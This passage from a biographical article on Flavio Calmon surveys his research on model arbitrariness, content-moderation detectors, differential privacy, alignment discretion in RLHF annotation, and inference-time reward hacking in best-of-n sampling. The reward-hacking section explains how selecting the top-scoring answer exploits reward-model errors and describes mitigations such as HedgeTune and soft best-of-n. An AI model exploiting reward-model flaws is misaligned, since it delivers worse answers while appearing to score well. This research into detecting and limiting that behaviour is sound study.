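Although this result is excellent by the usual measures, two of the corrections made scores depend much more on the random seed for half of the students and less for the other half. In another of the paper's illustrations, the corrected models still agreed about roughly half of the students, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin flip. A third correction method produced models that agreed on 90% of the ENEM sample, so the problem depends on the method.

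To remedy this, they averaged the scores of several corrected models. On the ENEM data, averages of 30 models were about as stable as the original uncorrected models, and on data about US high-school students 17 were enough. The averaged models also remained fair in these tests, although they could not prove that this always happens. Their theorem shows that the chance of two such averages differing by a given amount falls exponentially with the number of models, but the bound is loose. Keeping the chance of a 0.1 difference in one person's score below 5% would take almost 900 models, according to the formula.

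### Content moderation

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Juan Felipe Gomez, Caio Machado, Monteiro Paes and Calmon applied these ideas to language models that detect toxic posts. Gomez was in Harvard's physics department, and Machado, a socio-legal researcher at Oxford and the University of São Paulo, was a research fellow at Harvard. The team took two widely downloaded detectors and repeated the last stage of training with different random seeds, 40 times for one and 20 times for the other. They kept the 35 and 18 versions, respectively, whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from the original's.

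Versions of the first detector gave conflicting decisions on 34.2% of the posts in the test data, and versions of the second did so on 23.9%. Posts attacking LGBTQ people received conflicting decisions more often than misogynist or misandrist posts (about 35% compared with 30% for the first detector). With the second detector, racist posts received conflicting decisions more than twice as often as misogynist or misandrist ones. Conflicts were more common on posts that had divided human annotators, but they also occurred on some posts where the annotators were unanimous.

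Gomez and colleagues likened the detectors to judges who flip a coin in 34% of cases. This overstates the result, because their measure counts a post even if only one of 35 versions disagrees with the rest. Their own calculation implies that, where the first detector's versions disagreed, the average split was about 14% to 86%. The test posts were also unusually hard, since researchers had designed the datasets to challenge detectors, so the 34% figure could be much lower for an ordinary stream of posts. In the preprint, they gave the original first detector's accuracy as 83% on the dataset closest to its training data and only 58% to 68% on the other three.

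They based their legal argument on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows restrictions on expression only if they are provided by law and necessary. In their view, a decision that depends on a random seed follows no rule, so it violates the speaker's rights even if it is correct. They noted that the covenant binds states directly and companies only indirectly, through national laws and international frameworks. They asked for developers to disclose arbitrariness and for more human review of sensitive categories, but did not oppose automated moderation.

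### Whether arbitrariness is a wrong

Philosopher Kathleen Creel and legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that arbitrary decisions become a moral problem at scale and are not wrong in themselves. An applicant whom one lender refuses for no good reason may still get a loan from another, unless every lender uses the same model and so refuses the same people. Creel and Hellman therefore see deliberate randomisation as a possible remedy, whereas Gomez and colleagues treat randomness as the violation. The two positions fit different kinds of decision. A lottery can be a fair way to share scarce jobs or loans among equally qualified people, but permission to speak is not scarce, and a government that restricts it owes the speaker a reason.

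According to Hsu and Calmon, Creel and Hellman also see no moral harm in using the most accurate model. Hsu and Calmon agree, provided that a developer can identify that model, which is often impossible with limited data. Marx and colleagues kept a fifth of the 5,380 COMPAS records for testing, about 1,076 people. In a sample of that size, an error rate of one third has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably rank two models whose error rates differ by one point.

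Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas regard multiplicity as an opportunity. They argued in 2022 that if many models are equally accurate, a developer can choose one that is fairer or easier to interpret with little or no loss of accuracy. Marx and colleagues support such choices when the second goal is a real one, but they showed that many competing models may remain. On the COMPAS data, they looked for the models with the smallest difference in accuracy between African Americans and other groups, and found 102 competing models within one percentage point of the best on that criterion. Long and colleagues found that the step taken to improve fairness can itself increase arbitrariness.

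*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), a study by other researchers, complicates this reply. Cooper, Barocas and colleagues trained models on different samples of the same data and combined them. Once they had accounted for arbitrariness, fairness measures were equal or nearly equal across groups in almost all their tasks, without any fairness correction. Some apparent unfairness may therefore be instability, which averaging can reduce. But instability cannot explain all of it. In Long and colleagues' student example, the uncorrected models mostly agreed with one another and were still unfair, although they were all trained on the same sample.

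Marx and colleagues wanted developers to report multiplicity as routinely as they report test error, so that the people affected could have a say. They did not recommend one solution for every case. A developer might then give the favourable outcome to anyone about whom the models disagree, or decide not to use a model at all.

### Differential privacy and awards

Calmon continued to work on privacy, increasingly using differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change an output. Private training adds noise at each of thousands of steps, and engineers need to know how much protection remains at the end. In *The Saddle-Point Method in Differential Privacy* (2023), Alghamdi, Calmon, Asoodeh, Kosut, Sankar and Gomez expressed the total privacy loss as an integral and approximated it from its behaviour near one point, so the calculation time does not grow with the number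 of steps. The same year, Calmon, Hsu and two colleagues reported that differentially private training can increase predictive multiplicity. The group also won an NSF grant in 2023 for work on information theory and differential privacy. In 2025 Calmon, Kosut, Sankar and Anand Sarwate published a tutorial, *An Information Theorist's Tour of Differential Privacy*, which treats a private algorithm as a noisy channel from the data to the published result.

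In 2020 Harvard's dean of undergraduate studies commended Calmon for "Extraordinary Teaching during Extraordinary Times". In 2022 the Universidade de Brasília made him one of the first recipients of its alumni honour, the Título de Honra ao Mérito. The IEEE Information Theory Society also lists him as the recipient of an award from the Fairness in AI programme that the NSF ran with Amazon. In July 2024 the society gave him its James L. Massey Award, which recognises young scholars in information theory for both research and teaching.

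## Work on language models and public views on AI, 2025–2026

In 2025 Calmon and his group published work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and legal and ethical principles. Developers often align a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the preferred answers. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly without moving too far from its original behaviour.

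### Alignment discretion

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use the term "alignment discretion" for the latitude annotators or models have to decide which principle prevails when principles conflict or do not settle a case. Suppose a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer lists possible diseases, another recommends a doctor and a third tells the user to relax. Accuracy, referral to experts and the wish to calm the user each support a different answer. An annotator asked which answer is "better" has to choose among these principles, and the label does not record which one decided the choice.

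Judges have similar latitude when they apply broad laws to cases that nobody foresaw. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished rules, which either apply or do not, from principles, which a judge must weigh against one another. Courts build precedents slowly, and other courts can review and correct them. Annotators' choices get no such review, and a model trained on them can repeat them in millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues regard some discretion as unavoidable and want developers to measure and control it.

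To find out when annotators need discretion, they took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project on aligning a language model with public input. The principles include "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech". For each pair of answers, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which one better followed each principle, and allowed it to choose neither. They asked in both orders and dropped the few cases in which the order mattered. Each pair then falls into one of three classes:

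- consensus, if at least one principle supports one answer and none supports the other;
- conflict, if two principles support different answers;
- indifference, if no principle supports either answer.

A consensus leaves no room for discretion, so the first metric is the rate at which an annotator goes against it:

discretion arbitrariness = P(annotator picks the other answer | consensus).

Calmon's papers on predictive multiplicity use the word in a different sense. In those papers, arbitrariness comes from chance or from a choice between equally good models.

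Conflicts show how an annotator ranks the principles. For each pair of principles c and c′, Buyl and colleagues counted how often the annotator sided with c when the two conflicted. They then gave every principle a weight w so that

P(c prevails over c′) ≈ 1/(1 + e^−(w_c − w_c′)),

which is how chess ratings predict results. A principle that is one point ahead should prevail in 73% of conflicts, and one that is two points ahead in 88%. The last metric, discretion discrepancy, is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite order. It is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones and about 50% for unrelated ones.

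The authors applied these metrics to the test portions of two public datasets of human preferences: 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH) and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU). Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. The table gives the main results, with discrepancy measured against the human labels.

| Annotator | Against consensus, HH | Against consensus, PKU | Discrepancy, HH | Discrepancy, PKU |
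|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
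| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

The reward models trained on these labels ranked the principles much as the human annotators did, but the language models did not. RLHF brought the language models no closer to the annotators, and discrepancy was slightly higher after training in all four comparisons, although each difference is within the margin of error. Buyl and colleagues conclude that transferring human discretion from reward models to language models is an open problem.

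Their test may exaggerate the problem, though. RLHF trains a model to write answers, but in this test each model compared two answers it had not written. On HH, Llama-3 went against the consensus two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance. It may have been bad at comparing answers, in which case the figure is weak evidence about the answers it would write.

On HH, human annotators most often favoured rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came last. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly ranked democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top. Buyl and colleagues object that free speech, a fundamental right, consistently ranked below working rules such as "be helpful". But a low rank is to be expected, because the free-speech principle on their list opposes censorship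 even of potentially harmful content, and this part of HH is about avoiding harm.

The weakest part of the design is its use of GPT-4o to decide which answer each principle supports. GPT-4o almost never went against the consensus because its own judgments determined that consensus. The authors acknowledge this, and also that applying even a single principle can take discretion. In one of their published examples, a user wants to find a rich man to exploit for his money. One answer warns that this does not sound healthy, and the other suggests a different use of the user's time. GPT-4o labeled the warning as better protecting free speech, which is hard to make sense of.

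The human figure of 28.9% does not show that annotators were careless. Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, and the 21 principles were not their instructions. A consensus can also rest on one principle when the other twenty give no preference, so an annotator who goes against it for a good reason that is not on the list counts as arbitrary. Because the labels come from many people, the figure cannot distinguish erratic annotators from consistent ones who disagree with each other.

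Buyl and colleagues compare current alignment to a "kangaroo court", which is harsher than these numbers support. Their practical requests, which do not depend on the comparison, are for datasets to record annotators' reasons, for developers to publish discretion metrics with their models, and for people to be able to review how a system applies its principles.

### Best-of-n sampling and reward hacking

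The reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained agreed with the human label on only 75% to 79% of pairs. Their scores are a useful proxy for quality, but relying on them too heavily can make answers worse. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens in best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. This method does not require retraining the language model and often performs as well as RLHF.

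The paper compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and so pays too much. Similarly, the highest-scoring of many answers is likely to be one that the reward model overrates. With more answers, the reward model's score for the chosen answer keeps rising, but the answer's true quality may stop improving or fall, which is known as reward hacking.

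The effect is easiest to calculate if each proxy score is replaced by its percentile u, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the model's ordinary answers. All n answers fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the best of them has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. If r(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile u, the expected quality of the returned answer is

f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

For example (the numbers are not from the paper), suppose that answers between the 50th and 95th percentiles are good and all others are bad. The chance of returning a good answer from n draws is 0.95ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ, which is 45% for one draw, 75% for four and 8% for fifty. The first few draws help avoid the poor answers in the bottom half. After that, more draws mainly make it more likely that one lands in the top 5%, where the reward model is wrong.

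Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking threshold" for the point where true quality peaks. Their main theorem shows that expected quality changes direction at most once as n grows. They named it "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows quality to only rise, only fall, or fall and then rise.

The preprint's version, which covers any bounded measure of true quality, is also too general. If the top 1% of answers in the example are good as well, the chance of a good answer becomes 0.95ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which rises to 79% at five draws, falls to 46% at forty and rises again to 95% at three hundred. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if r(u) itself changes direction at most once.

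Their tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the threshold in a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and finds the n at which the slope of f is zero:

∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

In the first example the solution is 4.06, which rounds to four draws. Developers need the true scores only once, for calibration, and can get them from a source such as a stronger model that is too expensive to use on every answer. If that model makes the same mistakes as the proxy, HedgeTune will not correct them.

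A companion paper by Claudio Mayrink Verdun, Alex Oesterling, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Calmon describes soft best-of-n sampling, in which the system still draws n answers but returns each with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). When λ is zero, every drawn answer is equally likely, and when λ is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. A developer who distrusts the reward model can lower λ without changing n. HedgeTune can also set λ. It looks for the value at which a higher proxy score no longer goes with higher true quality among the drawn answers, weighted by their chance of selection.

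Soft best-of-n approximates the solution of a standard problem: to choose the distribution of answers π that maximises

E[proxy score] − (1/λ)·D(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the original model's distribution and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(λ·score) and rescales the results to add up to one. Nobody can compute it for a language model, because the rescaling involves every possible answer. Khalaf and colleagues proposed another approximation, best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of answers from a Poisson distribution, adds one and returns the highest-scoring answer. It has one setting where soft best-of-n has two. For evenly spread scores, its divergence from the original model is at most 0.007 above the minimum for the same average proxy score.

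They first tested these methods on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, generated with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. They made the proxy equal to the true score except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

For a more realistic test, they trained very small reward models (44 million parameters) on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. They used each model as the proxy to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where hacking appeared, tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak in true reward and avoided the decline. Where the proxy and the true reward disagreed throughout, the best setting was to ignore the proxy. The "true" reward was the score of another reward model,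 AlpacaRM, so the experiment measured agreement with AlpacaRM, not with people.

### Watermarking, interpretability and privacy

Two of Calmon's 2025 papers deal with watermarks, statistical patterns hidden in a language model's text so that a detector can recognise it later. *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* appeared at a workshop at the ICLR machine-learning conference. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, at NeurIPS, concerns text in which the next word is nearly certain, which leaves little room for a hidden pattern. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, the only 2026 paper in ML Anthology's list of his work, uses the sequential nature of language to help interpret language models. He also continued to publish on differential privacy, with one 2025 paper on the choice of noise and another that treats re-identification, attribute inference and data reconstruction together.

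### Public views

Most of Calmon's recorded positions on AI are in work he published with others. *Rigor in AI*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper by Alexandra Olteanu, Calmon and eight others, argues that rigorous AI work requires a broader conception of rigor, informed by responsible AI.

In April 2025 Calmon organised two days of panels at Harvard on AI in Brazil with Caio Machado, Mayrink Verdun and Lucas Monteiro Paes. Speakers came from universities, Brazil's foreign ministry and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Brazilian language-model developer Maritaca. They discussed data protection, regulation, the courts, work and education. One keynote speaker argued that the Global South should assert its agency in governing AI.

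DRCLAS, Harvard's centre for Latin American studies, hosted the event, and its programme lists Calmon for opening and closing remarks. *Exploring the Future of AI in Brazil*, the centre's report, describes discussions of limited computing infrastructure, uneven data and gaps in technical training. It concludes that Brazil needs investment in education, research and infrastructure, along with clearer regulation. These conclusions came from the event and are not statements by Calmon.

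The following month, he spoke for 23 minutes with Slavina Ancheva, a public-policy student, on a podcast of the Harvard Center for International Development. According to its description, the episode, *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025), covers how AI can narrow or widen the gap between rich and poor regions, with topics including bias and data diversity.

Calmon has made no known public statement on catastrophic risk from AI or on pausing its development. The closest he has come to commenting on regulation is advice he gave with co-authors, such as the call for developers of content-moderation systems to disclose arbitrariness. The closest he has come on his own is a 2017 remark to The Harvard Crimson about engineers and public debate.

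### Awards

In April 2025, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* won the best-paper award at NENLP, a New England meeting on natural language processing, according to infotheorylab.

In 2026 Calmon, still an associate professor, received his school's McDonald Award for mentoring. Students, postdoctoral researchers and colleagues write the nominations. According to Harvard SEAS's *Flavio Calmon receives Capers and Marion McDonald Award for Excellence in Mentoring*, he first teaches students a structure for formulating problems and doing research, then gives them more independence as they gain experience. One nominator described him as "someone they trust for advice and direction".
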